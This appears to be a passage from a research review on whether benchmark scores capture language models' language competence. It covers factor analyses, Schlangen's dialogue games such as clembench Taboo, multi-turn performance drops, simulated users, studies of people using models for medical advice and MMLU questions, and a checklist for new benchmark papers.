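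Zhu also tested for separate factors, and the strict rule based on random tables kept only one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5 percent of the shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Most companies no longer publish the size of their models, so Zhu used release date much as Kearns used size. Removing the part of each score that release date could predict lowered the largest factor's share to 59.6 percent, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true drop could be zero or twice as large. The four work benchmarks didn't form their own factor under the strict rule, with or without this adjustment.

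Zhu also left out one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the missing scores, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. This improvement was small but statistically reliable with linear methods, which predicted best. It reversed with decision-tree methods, which predicted less well overall. The three factors also improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information wasn't specific to paid work.

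The two tests can produce different results because, with only 96 configurations, a second factor must be quite strong to stand out from random variation, whereas a slight improvement in prediction can be detectable. Together, the results suggest that one number captures most, but not all, of the differences between current models. It remains unclear whether the four work benchmarks measure something the others don't, because when one was withheld, the other three were always available to help predict it. Withholding all four at once would have been a better test.

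For a new benchmark, Zhu recommends running both tests and publishing the results. If a simple average of existing scores predicts the new scores as well as several factors do, and the benchmark forms no factor of its own, its scores may mostly show that newer models are better.

### Why the common factor need not be language competence

All these analyses depend on differences between models, so they can't detect an ability that every model has to the same degree. Suppose the invented table had a fourth column for English grammar, with a score of 95 for all five models. Grammar would have a loading of 0, even though no model could answer the other questions without it. Real models are close to this case if Mahowald and colleagues are right that language models have largely mastered the rules of English. A factor analysis of strong models would then almost entirely miss grammar, the part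 of competence that linguists have studied most.

Abilities that vary together are not necessarily the same ability. Developers usually train larger models on more text of every kind and with better methods, so grammar, factual knowledge and arithmetic can all improve at once, even if a model handles them separately. Similarly, across a population, people who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on reasoning tests, yet a person with global aphasia can lose language and keep the ability to reason.

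Researchers need to change something in a model to find out how that model's abilities divide. Kearns acknowledges that his analysis is observational and can't show what causes the scores. He suggests intervening on the circuits inside models, as Hanna and colleagues did to study grammar and reasoning. Researchers can also change the training data. In the experiment on choosing pretraining text, selecting text for pronoun puzzles helped the model predict last words but left it close to guessing on exam subjects, even though scores on such benchmarks tend to rise together across ordinary models.

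A common factor also reflects only what its benchmarks share. Zhang and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice questions, and Kearns used only those. A factor from such data may combine knowledge, reasoning and skill at answering isolated questions, but it can't include the ability to notice a misunderstanding during a conversation, because none of the questions test it.

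## What do single-step tasks leave out of ordinary language use?

Scores on many benchmarks can rise even if none of them test some important ability. Schlangen thinks this has happened with conversation, and argued in 2019 that people show their language competence in repeated tasks and settings that involve more than language. Benchmarks mostly pose single questions that a person can answer quickly, such as whether an elephant in a picture is asleep.

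Exams for people also leave out parts of ordinary language use. In an example from *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023), Steff takes a language test for university admission, which consists of reading short paragraphs and answering questions about them. Outside, Steff sees a friend and says "next time", and the friend replies "Drinks?" The examiners don't need to test this kind of exchange because anyone who takes the exam has had years of such conversations, which a model may not have had.

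Isolated tasks are common even in research that combines language with images or simulated spaces. *Visually Grounded Language Learning* (Suglia, Konstas and Lemon, 2023) lists roughly 65 datasets in this area, about 20 of which require a model to communicate with another agent. Some of these 20 are very small. One has 430 conversations, compared with 1.1 million questions in the balanced visual question answering dataset.

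### Assembling furniture with a robot

Schlangen illustrates the gap with an invented story, in which a household robot helps someone put together flat-packed furniture. Five moments in it involve uses of language that rarely occur in ordinary written text:

- The person sends the robot to fetch the box cutter "from the drawer in the other room". These words refer to particular objects in the house, and the robot can show that it understands by bringing the right one.
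- The robot shouts back "Which one", because the cutter isn't in the drawer with the tools. It has understood part of the request and asks for the rest.
- Later, the person looks at a screw and wonders whether it is the right type. "No, the other one," the robot says. This isn't a full sentence, but there is nothing wrong with it, and it answers a question that the person hasn't asked aloud.
- "Can you pass me the torx?" has the form of a question about the robot's abilities, but it is a request.
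- The robot hands over the tool and asks, "That's a torx then?" It has just learned a word, and we would expect it to use the word correctly from then on.

Schlangen contrasts this with a question from SuperGLUE. The model reads a paragraph about Barq's root beer, which the Coca-Cola Company bottles, and has to say whether the drink is a Pepsi product. The paragraph contains the information needed to answer, and the answer has no further consequences.

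### Describing a kitchen with and without a reason

The furniture story shows what can happen in a conversation, but not how often it happens. *The Task Matters* (Ilinykh, Zarrieß and Schlangen, 2018) compares descriptions of photographs that people wrote with and without a practical purpose.

The purpose came from a game called MeetUp. Two players start in different rooms of a building, and each sees only a photograph of the room they are in. Each can move around without the other noticing, and they win by ending up in the same room. To find out whether they have, they must send each other typed descriptions of what they see. The buildings contain several rooms of the same type, so "I'm in a bedroom" may not be enough.

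The researchers collected 25 games. They then showed 33 of the photographs to other workers and asked for captions of at least eight words describing the important parts of each picture.

| | Captions | Messages in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Number of descriptions | 132 | 268 |
| Average length in words | 12.5 | 8.6 |
| Phrases per description that refer to the room or its objects | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Uses of "beautiful" or "nice" | 15 | 0 |

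One caption writer praised a kitchen as so clean that you could eat off the floor. A player in the same kitchen mentioned wood floors and a poster with the word "CONTRATTO" on it. When both players later thought they were in that kitchen, the other player mentioned "the big Contratto poster". The poster is very useful for telling one kitchen from another, even though it isn't the most important thing in a kitchen.

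The difference in length is less convincing, because the caption instructions set a minimum of eight words and players spread their descriptions over several messages. In the final phase of the games, when players were checking whether they were in the same room, they wrote about 42 words per photograph, far more than a single caption contains. The study was also a small pilot, and only one person marked the referring phrases. The difference in what people mention is easier to trust because it follows from what the players needed to find out.

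Workers who wrote captions for SNLI had no partner who needed the information, so a model can learn little from their sentences about how people choose words to help someone.

### Why separate items can't contain a shared goal

A standard test set treats its items as independent samples, so their order doesn't matter, and the score is an average. In a conversation, what a speaker says affects what they hear next. If someone asked a robot for a box cutter and it brought a screwdriver, the person would complain before moving on.

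Researchers can cut a recorded conversation into test items, each containing everything said so far and the next turn to predict. This supplies the context but fixes the rest of the conversation. Suppose the robot in the recording asks "Which one?", but the model offers to look in every drawer. That may be just as helpful, but it doesn't match the recording, and the recording can't show how the person would have responded to it. Schlangen considers a recorded turn an even poorer standard of correctness than a reference translation, itself a doubtful standard.

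Separate items also can't show whether a model recovers from its mistakes. Suppose a model gets 95 percent of turns right and its mistakes are independent. It will complete 20 turns without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A model that notices and corrects its mistakes may still reach the goal almost every time, while one that doesn't may fail in most conversations, even though both have the same average score on isolated turns.

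Tests based on TEACh, a collection of conversations about household chores, are a partial solution. The model reads a recorded conversation and predicts the actions that should follow. A simulator carries them out, and the score depends on the result, such as whether all the plates are on the table, so the model can take a different route from the person in the recording. But to test whether the model can work toward a goal with someone else, researchers need to give it a partner who responds to its messages.

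### Tasks, worlds and games in symbols

Schlangen made the difference precise with three definitions. Each lists components, including a verbal description, D, that the others have to fit.

A **language task** is a tuple (S, A, L, D), where L: S → A maps inputs to outputs, which Schlangen calls states (S) and actions (A). In SNLI, a state is a pair of sentences and the actions are the three labels.

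A **micro-world**, or environment, is a tuple (S, A, W, R, D), where S is a set of states, A a set of actions, R a set of rewards, and D a description. The function W: S × A → S × R takes the current state and an action, and returns a new state and a reward. If a simulated robot opens a drawer, for example, the drawer is open in the new state. The description names the part of the real world that the micro-world imitates. A program can imitate some things completely, such as a chessboard, but can only approximate others, such as the inside of a house.

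An **interaction game** is (P, A, o, T, E, D):

- P is the set of players. One of them is Nature, which reports what happens but has no interest in who wins.
- A contains a set of permitted actions for each player.
- The function o determines which players can observe an action.
- T determines who may act next, given who did what last.
- E takes the whole sequence of actions and returns an evaluation, such as success or failure.

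A language game is an interaction game in which players have to carry out language tasks. In free chat, two players can say anything at any time, but neither can win or lose, so the outcome is always "undecided". Schlangen calls free chat an interaction setting rather than a game.

L specifies the right action for one state, whereas E scores a whole sequence of actions, and very different sequences can succeed. For example, the robot may ask about the drawer or search every drawer, as long as the furniture gets built.

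### The word-guessing game Taboo

Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023), in *clembench*, adapted Taboo for language models. Their rules fit Schlangen's definition as follows:

| Component | In Taboo |
|---|---|
| Players (P) | A describer, a guesser and Nature |
| Actions (A) | The describer gives a clue that avoids the target word and three related words. The guesser names one word. Nature hands out the words and passes on clues and guesses. |
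| Who sees what (o) | Only the describer and Nature see the target and the related words. Both players see the clues and guesses. |
| Turn-taking (T) | Nature starts. The describer and the guesser then take turns, with at most three guesses. |
| Evaluation (E) | Success if the guesser names the target within three guesses, failure otherwise |
| Description (D) | The party game Taboo |

A program called the Game Master plays the role of Nature. It also checks that every clue and guess follows the rules, and stops the game if one doesn't. A pair that finds the word on guess n scores 100/n, which is 100, 50 or about 33. A pair that follows the rules but never finds the word scores 0.

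Schlangen and colleagues give an example with the target word "ugly". The describer first describes it as something "not pleasing to the eye", and the guesser says "eyesore". The describer then explains that the word is more about a quality of a person or thing than a nuisance. The guesser says "ugly", and the pair scores 50.

The first guess is an ordinary single-step task. Its state is a definition and its action is a word, so a researcher could build a dataset from thousands of definitions. The second guess has a state that contains the first clue, the wrong guess "eyesore" and the second clue, which makes little sense without that wrong guess. A guesser who had said "monster" would have needed a different second clue. The describer also has to work out from the wrong guess what the first clue failed to convey. The game therefore consists of single-step tasks, but each player's answer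 becomes part of the other's next task.

Taboo still leaves out most of what happens in the furniture story. The players have no objects in front of them, and the guesser can't ask questions. Researchers need an account of what conversation requires before they can decide which other games to add.

### What a speaker has to know and do

The account comes from Schlangen (2023), in *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do*. He starts from face-to-face conversation, in which the participants are similar enough to take a lot of shared knowledge for granted. But they are also independent, so they have to keep checking whether they really share it. He concludes that a speaker needs the same four stores of knowledge as a reader, a fifth for other agents, and four processes that use and update them:

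| Part of the model | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Which forms express which meanings | Knowing who bit whom in "The dog bit the man" |
| World | General knowledge | If a coat won't go into a suitcase "because it was too small", "it" is the suitcase |
| Situation | The surroundings, or the events that someone describes | Using the tape on the table when someone asks you to put up a poster |
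| Discourse | What people have said and how it fits together | Understanding "No, he's busy" as an answer about whether John is coming |
| Other agents | What others believe, want and intend | Telling whether "It's late" means yes or no to a coffee |
| Incremental processing | Updating all this while someone is still speaking | Nodding halfway through a sentence |
| Conversational grounding | Establishing what both speakers now take as shared | Asking "Which one?" |
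| Incremental learning | Keeping words and facts picked up along the way | Using "torx" later |
| Multimodal grounding | Connecting words with objects, gestures and faces | Finding the drawer that someone points at |

Schlangen predicts that researchers will find something like these nine parts in any model that can do all this, though his prediction could turn out to be false. He doesn't recommend building a system from them.

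The list is meant to connect the design of a game with the abilities it tests. Unfamiliar objects, for example, make the players work harder to agree on what to call them. Spoken conversation relies more on incremental processing than typed messages do. Strict roles, with one player giving orders and the other following them, reduce the need to think about what the other player knows.

Existing tasks can look quite limited by this standard. In visual dialogue, a model answers a series of questions about a picture. It must keep track of the earlier questions but never asks one itself, so it hardly needs conversational grounding. Chalamalasetti and colleagues used the list to choose a varied set of games. In one, a model answers a travel agent's questions. Between questions, the Game Master asks the model what the agent already knows, which tests how well the model keeps track of another agent's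 knowledge.

This goes much further than saying that a task requires "commonsense reasoning", but the design of a game doesn't guarantee how people or models will play it. Schlangen's group gave both MeetUp players the same powers so that they would work out a plan together, but often one player stopped moving and answered the other's questions. Models may also succeed without using the intended ability. A Taboo guesser could do well by associating words, without considering what the describer means. Chalamalasetti and colleagues claim only that the game requires a minimal model of other agents, so it can't support a strong conclusion about a player's ability to model others.

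### Is a small world too easy?

SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, controlled a simulated arm above a table of coloured blocks. Sarah Lawrence College's *SHRDLU the Robot* describes how the program followed typed English instructions and discussed the reasons for its actions. Schlangen acknowledges that SHRDLU's conversations count as a dialogue game under his definition.

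In a 1985 passage that Schlangen quotes, the philosopher John Haugeland argued that SHRDLU did so well only because its blocks world contained nothing that required real understanding. Physicists can ignore friction when they study motion because its effects are fairly small and they know where it occurs. Haugeland thought that a theory of common sense can't set everyday life aside in the same way. He wrote that the blocks world resembles a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck". In a longer extract on the blog The Universe of Discourse (2026), he adds that a micro-world "simply eliminates" the essential questions of AI.

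The MIT laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* described the blocks world and children's stories as better suited to the laboratory's research on language and common sense than the puzzles and games of early AI.

Haugeland's objection also applies to Taboo, where nobody misremembers the rules on purpose, takes offence or changes their mind about the goal. But Winograd wrote SHRDLU specifically for its blocks, while a general model can play Taboo without special preparation, so the model's result is better evidence of what it might do elsewhere. That evidence is weaker if developers train the model on the same games.

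Schlangen's answer is to start with simple games and remove the simplifications one at a time, for instance by moving from typed to spoken messages or from a fixed scene to a changing one. Haugeland's comparison with friction suggests a way to interpret the results. If each change lowers scores by a modest, predictable amount, the simple game was a reasonable approximation. But if a model that plays well fails completely once the objects are unfamiliar, the simple game had removed the real difficulty. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) starts with a more complex setting, using recordings of people talking as they cooperate in a video game. It argues that research limited to text chat or simple environments neglects much of what people do with language.

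Games also depend on separability, the assumption behind Minsky and Papert's collection of micro-worlds. In the furniture story, the robot has to remember the request, look at the drawers and consider which of them the person had in mind before it asks "Which one?" Relying on separability is risky because a model might do each of these in a separate game and still fail to combine them. Researchers could test the assumption by checking how well results in simple games predict results in a game that needs several of the same abilities at once.

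### Reading is language use too

People also spend a lot of time reading, and few people would say a reader's understanding of a novel is incomplete because they can't ask the author questions. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that there are several kinds of understanding. Its example is the instruction to "perform a backflip and land in a split". Someone who uses the phrase correctly throughout an essay on acrobatics understands it in one sense. Connecting the words to movements is a second kind of understanding, and working out what a speaker intends by them is a third.

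In his 2023 paper on general language understanding, Schlangen arranges uses of language by how easily the other person can respond and how much context the two share. Friends talking in a kitchen are at one extreme and a technical report is at the other. The report's author has to spell out much more, because readers can't interrupt and may know nothing about the circumstances. Schlangen grants that people may be able to understand such a text without thinking about its author.

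Schlangen follows the linguist Charles Fillmore, who called face-to-face conversation the "basic and primary use of language". Children talk with their caregivers long before they can read. NLP research moved in the opposite direction, from formal writing toward conversation, although Schlangen cautions that this need not be significant.

The order in which people or models learn to converse and read affects what we can conclude from a test. A person who reads well almost certainly learned to converse first, so we can also infer something about their conversation from a reading exam. A model that learned mainly from written text may have acquired the two abilities in a different order, or only one of them. Reading tasks are still good tests of reading, but researchers have to test conversation separately. Schlangen therefore wants general evaluations to cover both, and in 2023 he found that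 all the large ones concentrated on text with little interaction or shared context.

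## Do test scores predict how well a model handles real interaction?

If scores on reading and exam questions predicted how well a model converses, separate tests of conversation would hardly be necessary. Researchers can check whether they do by giving the same models ordinary tests and then having them interact with another model, a program that simulates the user, or a person.

### How a program referees games between models

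clembench, the collection of dialogue games that includes Taboo, needs no human players or judges. Chalamalasetti and colleagues usually have one model play every role, which they call self-play. The Game Master program that enforces the rules also requires a fixed format, such as starting every clue with "CLUE:", and aborts the game if a player keeps giving invalid replies.

The benchmark measures rule-following and skill separately. P is the percentage of games that the players complete. Q is the average quality of the completed games, from 0 to 100, and its meaning depends on the game. In the drawing game, one player describes a grid of characters and the other tries to reproduce it, so quality depends on how many cells match. In the reference game, one player describes one of three grids and the other has to pick it out, so quality is either 100 or 0. The overall score combines the two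 measures:

clemscore = P × Q / 100

GPT-4 had the best result in 2023, a clemscore of 59.5, with a P of 96.1 and a Q of 61.9.

The two measures can change independently. In Taboo, GPT-3 completed 29 percent of its games with an average quality of 76, while the newer GPT-3.5 completed 69 percent with an average quality of 72. The newer model was much better at keeping to the rules, but apparently no better at the game. (GPT-3 may have completed mostly the easier rounds, which would make its quality score look too good.)

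An aborted game doesn't always mean the players failed to communicate. GPT-4 completed only 77.5 percent of its drawing games, compared with 97.5 percent for GPT-3.5. In some of the failed games, it put all its drawing instructions into one message instead of giving them one at a time. A human partner could probably have drawn the picture anyway. When GPT-4 kept to the format, the drawings were much better than GPT-3.5's, scoring 89 for quality compared with 60.

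### People and models on the same games

In 2025, Schlangen and colleagues reported how people did on four of the original games. They played 10 to 15 rounds of each game, followed the rules every time and had an average quality score of 86.93. The best model on the clembench leaderboard, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 82.23 on the same games.

Newer models have since passed the human average. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, tested nine models on 14 clembench games in August 2026. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a clemscore of 91.8 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had 84.4. The best model whose parameters are public, Nemotron-3-Ultra, had 68.2. The table compares people with two OpenAI models on the four games that people played. To make the figures comparable, it multiplies quality by the share of games completed, which was 100 percent for people:

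| Game | People | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle: guess a five-letter word from feedback on the letters | 72 | 4 | 64 |
| Taboo | 80.5 | 72 | 95 |
| Drawing | 95 | 69 | 100 |
| Reference | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Average | 87 | 55 | 90 |

The comparison is rough, because the sets of rounds changed between versions of the benchmark. Self-play may also help a model, since a guesser that is a copy of the describer is likely to make the same associations. There is a small hint of this in the 2023 results, where GPT-3.5's Taboo clues led to a quality score of 72 when GPT-3.5 was guessing and only 63 when the stronger GPT-4 was. However, GPT-4 was the slightly better partner in the drawing and reference games. None of these scores measures how well a model would play with a person.

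In 2023, Chalamalasetti and colleagues described scores on the games as far from saturated. By August 2026, GPT-5.4 was scoring 97 or more in English on at least seven of the 14 games, including one that tests whether a model can keep track of what a travel agent already knows. The games still separate GPT-5.4 from its competitors, but most no longer reveal much about its weaknesses. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.8 is still its developer's newest model.

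Hakimov and colleagues also ran the games in 29 other languages. English scores predicted performance in smaller languages well for some models but very poorly for others. GPT-5.4 scored 91.8 in English and 92.0 in Maltese, while Mistral Large 3, whose parameters are public, scored 54.6 in English and 12.3 in Maltese.

The researchers used two language models to translate the games, and native speakers checked the translations in only six languages. Some low scores probably come from faults in the translated games. All nine models scored 5 or less in Spanish and Portuguese on a game about sorting objects together, although GPT-5.4 scored at least 99 on it in every other language. Hakimov and colleagues attribute a few such near-zero results to how the program reads replies, not to the models' competence.

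### Do the games measure something other tests miss?

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, compared games such as Taboo with large question-answering benchmarks such as MMLU. They found that the games distinguished better models from worse ones more effectively than the benchmarks did. They also gave the models cognitive tests of abilities such as working memory and theory of mind (working out what others believe or want). Scores for causal and logical reasoning correlated with results on both the games and the benchmarks. Scores for social and emotional skills correlated more with the games than with the benchmarks, as did scores for executive functions (the abilities that control attention and behaviour).

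This is roughly the pattern one would expect if games require players to keep track of a partner and a goal. But games may also separate models well simply because weak models can't keep to the format. In *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, a 2026 study of small models, Qwen3.5-2B (about 2 billion parameters) completed 28.6 percent of its games with an average quality of 41.7, which gives a clemscore of 11.9. If it had completed every game at the same quality, its clemscore would have been 41.7, so most of its low score comes from breaking the rules.

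Hakimov and colleagues compared the English clemscore ranking of five models with their rankings on four other tests. They used Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings:

| Other test | What it consists of | Tau with clemscore |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Users vote for the better of two models' replies | 0.60 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.40 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 0.20 |
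| BrowseComp | Finding hard-to-locate facts on the web | 0.00 |

Agreement falls as the tests become less conversational. Hakimov and colleagues say they would expect this if the games measure something that existing benchmarks miss. They call the figures descriptive rather than statistically significant, because five models form only ten pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by 0.2.

Nemotron-3-Ultra accounts for much of the disagreement. It came third of the five models on the games but 91st on LMArena, which ranks many more models. Without it, the agreement with GPQA Diamond rises to 0.67, while the agreement with BrowseComp stays at 0. Its results also show that a model can be good at reaching goals under fixed rules without being one people like talking to.

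### The same request in one message or several

Games and exams differ in many ways, so comparing scores on them doesn't isolate the effect of interaction. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) kept the task the same and changed only how the model received it. They took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving maths problems, and split each into smaller pieces. A user might first ask for a program that sorts names, then mention that it should ignore capital letters, and later add that some names are missing. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

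The 15 models the researchers tested scored 39 percent lower on average when the information came over several turns. The rewording of the instructions explains little of this drop, since models given all the pieces in a single message did about 95 percent as well as with the original instruction.

To find out what had gone wrong, the team ran each conversation repeatedly and looked at the spread of scores:

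- **Aptitude** is the score at the 90th percentile, roughly how well the model does when things go well.
- **Unreliability** is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, or how much depends on luck.

Aptitude fell only modestly, but unreliability more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early, and stick to it even after new information had made it wrong. An average score on isolated turns can't show this failure to recover.

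The models in that experiment are now old, so the figure of 39 percent shouldn't be applied to those of late 2026. But in May 2026, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) wrote in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models still had the gap. They trained smaller models to close it without help from a stronger one. One copy of a model, the teacher, received the complete request. Another copy received the same information over several turns and learned to match the teacher's behaviour. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-turn performance.

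That result suggests that the models already had the skills to do the tasks and needed to learn how to use them in a conversation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, arguing that the drop comes from a breakdown in the interaction between user and model, not from a lack of capability. They say the model misjudges what the user wants, and a method designed to correct this greatly reduced the drop.

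If capability means writing a correct program from a full description, the models have it. But in Schlangen's account of situated language use, a speaker also has to work out what another person intends, so a model that writes good code but misreads a half-finished request lacks part of general language competence.

### How much depends on the simulated user

Simulated users are cheap and repeatable, but their behaviour affects the scores. *Claw-Eval*, a benchmark for agents, includes a test of this. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a Claude model normally plays the user in conversations and also judges the results. The researchers replaced it in both roles with a model from Google and then with one from OpenAI, and ran all the conversations again. The score is the percentage of tasks that a model completes in all three of its attempts:

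| Model tested | Claude Opus 4.6 as user and judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as user and judge | GPT-5.4 as user and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 63.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8 | 57.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.5 | 55.3 | 47.4 |

Claude came first in all three settings, so a Claude model favouring its own family can't explain its lead. But its score fell by 18 points when GPT-5.4 took over as simulated user and judge. Gemini's fell by almost 32, which put it behind GPT-5.4. *Claw-Eval* attributes the lower scores to differences in how quickly simulated users release information and how lenient the judges are. Because both roles changed at once, the results don't show which mattered more.

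Even Claude's first place is less secure than it looks. All nine scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 38, and if the test had 38 tasks, Claude's 2.6-point lead over the runner-up amounts to one task.

### Conversations with people

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmark papers, also led a study of medical advice, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public written descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor later. Each participant was randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally consult.

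| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Neither the models' medical exam scores nor tests in which another model played the patient predicted the fall from 94.9 percent to under 34.5 percent.

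The transcripts suggest that both the people and the models contributed to the poor results. People often left out details that the model needed. Models often mentioned a relevant condition alongside other suggestions, but people didn't always choose the right one. A doctor would normally ask about missing symptoms and check that the patient had understood, which is the conversational grounding that Schlangen describes. But no group in the study consulted a doctor, so the study can't show how much better a skilled human adviser would have done with the same people. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions.

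*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) makes a similar comparison with ordinary test questions. The researchers measured accuracy on 396 MMLU questions for a model alone, for people alone, and for people after they talked to the model. When using the model, people saw the question and decided for themselves what to type. The study covered two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and produced 7,336 conversations.

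A model's accuracy when tested alone poorly predicted the accuracy people reached with it, and the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. A user may leave out half the question and get a wrong answer from a model that would have answered the full question correctly. Users who know the subject may also notice the model's mistakes. Because the result depends on both the user and the model, a benchmark that tests the model alone measures only part of what produces it.

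ChatBench also fine-tuned a simulated user on some of the real conversations. On questions the simulated user hadn't seen, this raised the correlation between its estimates of how well people would do with a model and the real results by more than 0.2. Simulated users may thus become a reasonable substitute for people, but researchers need real conversations to build and check them.

### When rankings survive and scores don't

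Other research is much more favorable to standard benchmarks. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (2025), Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues compared human evaluations of four chat versions of Llama 2 with the models' scores on 160 standard benchmarks. More than 2,000 people evaluated the models in over 11,000 single-turn and 2,000 multi-turn dialogues. Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the human evaluations. A few human evaluations, including some of safety and of honesty under adversarial questioning, correlated negatively with the benchmarks or not at all.

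This doesn't contradict the medical study, because a correlation depends on how models compare with one another, not on how high they score. Suppose two models score 90 and 70 on complete instructions, and each loses 39 percent of its score when the information arrives in pieces. Their scores fall to about 55 and 43. The single-turn test still ranks them correctly, but it greatly overstates how well they do in conversation. SQuAD had the same weakness, since it ranked systems well on new kinds of text but made them look closer to human performance than they were.

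The four Llama 2 models came from one family and ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so a benchmark whose scores mainly reflect model size could predict which of them people prefer without testing anything that conversation requires.

*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) examines models that are closer in size. It uses the answers of more than 4,000 language models to 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. The preferences come from reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people or a stronger model would prefer. These reward models scored each language model's replies to a separate set of instructions.

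The researchers then compared models in pairs and checked how often the one with the higher total benchmark score also got the higher helpfulness score from a reward model. This happened in 60.5 percent of pairs among models with at least 30 billion parameters, but in only 54.2 percent among those with at least 70 billion, which is barely better than chance.

An ordinary benchmark total counts every question equally. Gutierrez and colleagues tried giving each question its own weight:

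s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

Here xₖ is a model's score on question k, and wₖ is the weight of that question. The researchers trained the weights to give preferred models higher totals, then applied them to models not used in the training. The share of correctly ordered pairs among the largest models rose from 54.2 to 77.8 percent. So the old questions contained information about which models would be preferred, but equal weighting had largely hidden it.

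The improvement depends on the reward model. With another model also meant to measure helpfulness, the share rose only from 48.0 to 62.0 percent. All of these preferences concern single replies to instructions, so they can't show whether a reweighted benchmark would predict success over several turns.

Almost any sensible benchmark is good enough for choosing between a very weak model and a very strong one. Benchmarks are much less reliable for choosing among the best few, as Nemotron's results and the changes in ranking in *Claw-Eval* also suggest. A model's score when tested alone is weak evidence of how often a person will succeed with its help, so researchers have to measure that directly.

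### Long, open-ended work

Outside benchmarks, people also give models work that takes hours or days and has no single correct answer. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects of this kind, in areas such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took human professionals about 29 hours on average. The agent receives the client's written brief and files, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

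In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5 percent of the projects, although leading models already did very well on many exams. Exam scores at the time were a poor guide to how well a model could do this paid work. Progress on the projects has since been very fast. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

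Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a wider pattern in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which is cheaper when a program can score the attempts, for example by checking a proof or running code.

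Dialogue games are among the verifiable tasks, since a program can check whether a guesser has said "ugly". It can't easily check whether a worried person has understood medical advice. High scores on the games may therefore overstate how well a model handles conversation in general, especially if developers train on similar games. The Remote Labor Index shows that models can improve quickly on open-ended work too, although even the best one still fell short of the professional on most projects.

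The index is only indirect evidence about language competence. An agent has to understand a long brief and keep to it through many steps, which is a demanding test of reading. But its success may also depend on other skills, such as using design software or making an animation look good. The agent also gets the whole brief at the start and can communicate only through the finished work, whereas a human freelancer could ask the client what "modern but warm" means and show them a draft.

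## What should a paper introducing a new task have to show?

A new-task paper usually contains a dataset, a baseline and a list of capabilities that the task supposedly requires. Researchers have proposed four kinds of addition:

| Addition | What readers would learn | Main cost | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated capability and its relation to other tasks | What a score means, and what would count against that reading | Time, and some theory of the capability | Mostly reviews of finished benchmarks |
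| Ratings of what each item demands | Why a system fails, and how it may do on other tasks | Small, if a language model does the rating | 20 benchmarks and 15 models |
| A measure of learning speed | How much a system already brings to the task | Repeated training | Two datasets in 2019 |
| Upkeep after publication | Whether scores are still informative | New items for as long as the benchmark lasts | Four tasks on one platform in 2021 |

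### Naming the capability

Schlangen ended his 2020 paper by asking researchers to reason more explicitly about how tasks relate to capabilities and how capabilities relate to one another. He advised them to reconnect with linguistics and with cognitive and developmental psychology, which study what makes up language competence.

An explicit claim about which capabilities a task needs leads to predictions. If two tasks need similar capabilities, a learning method that works for one should also work for the other. If the same pretrained model helps with some tasks but not others, the tasks it helps with probably have something in common. Researchers need terms from a theory of language to say what that is.

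Two later proposals turn this kind of advice into forms that authors can fill in. One is the checklist that Bean and colleagues drew up after their review of 445 papers:

1. Define the phenomenon, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure nothing else. If answers must follow a strict format, for example, test separately whether models can produce it.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
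4. Explain the weaknesses of any dataset you reuse.
5. Check for contamination and hold some items back.
6. Report uncertainty when comparing models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the task and metric, and compare the benchmark with similar ones.

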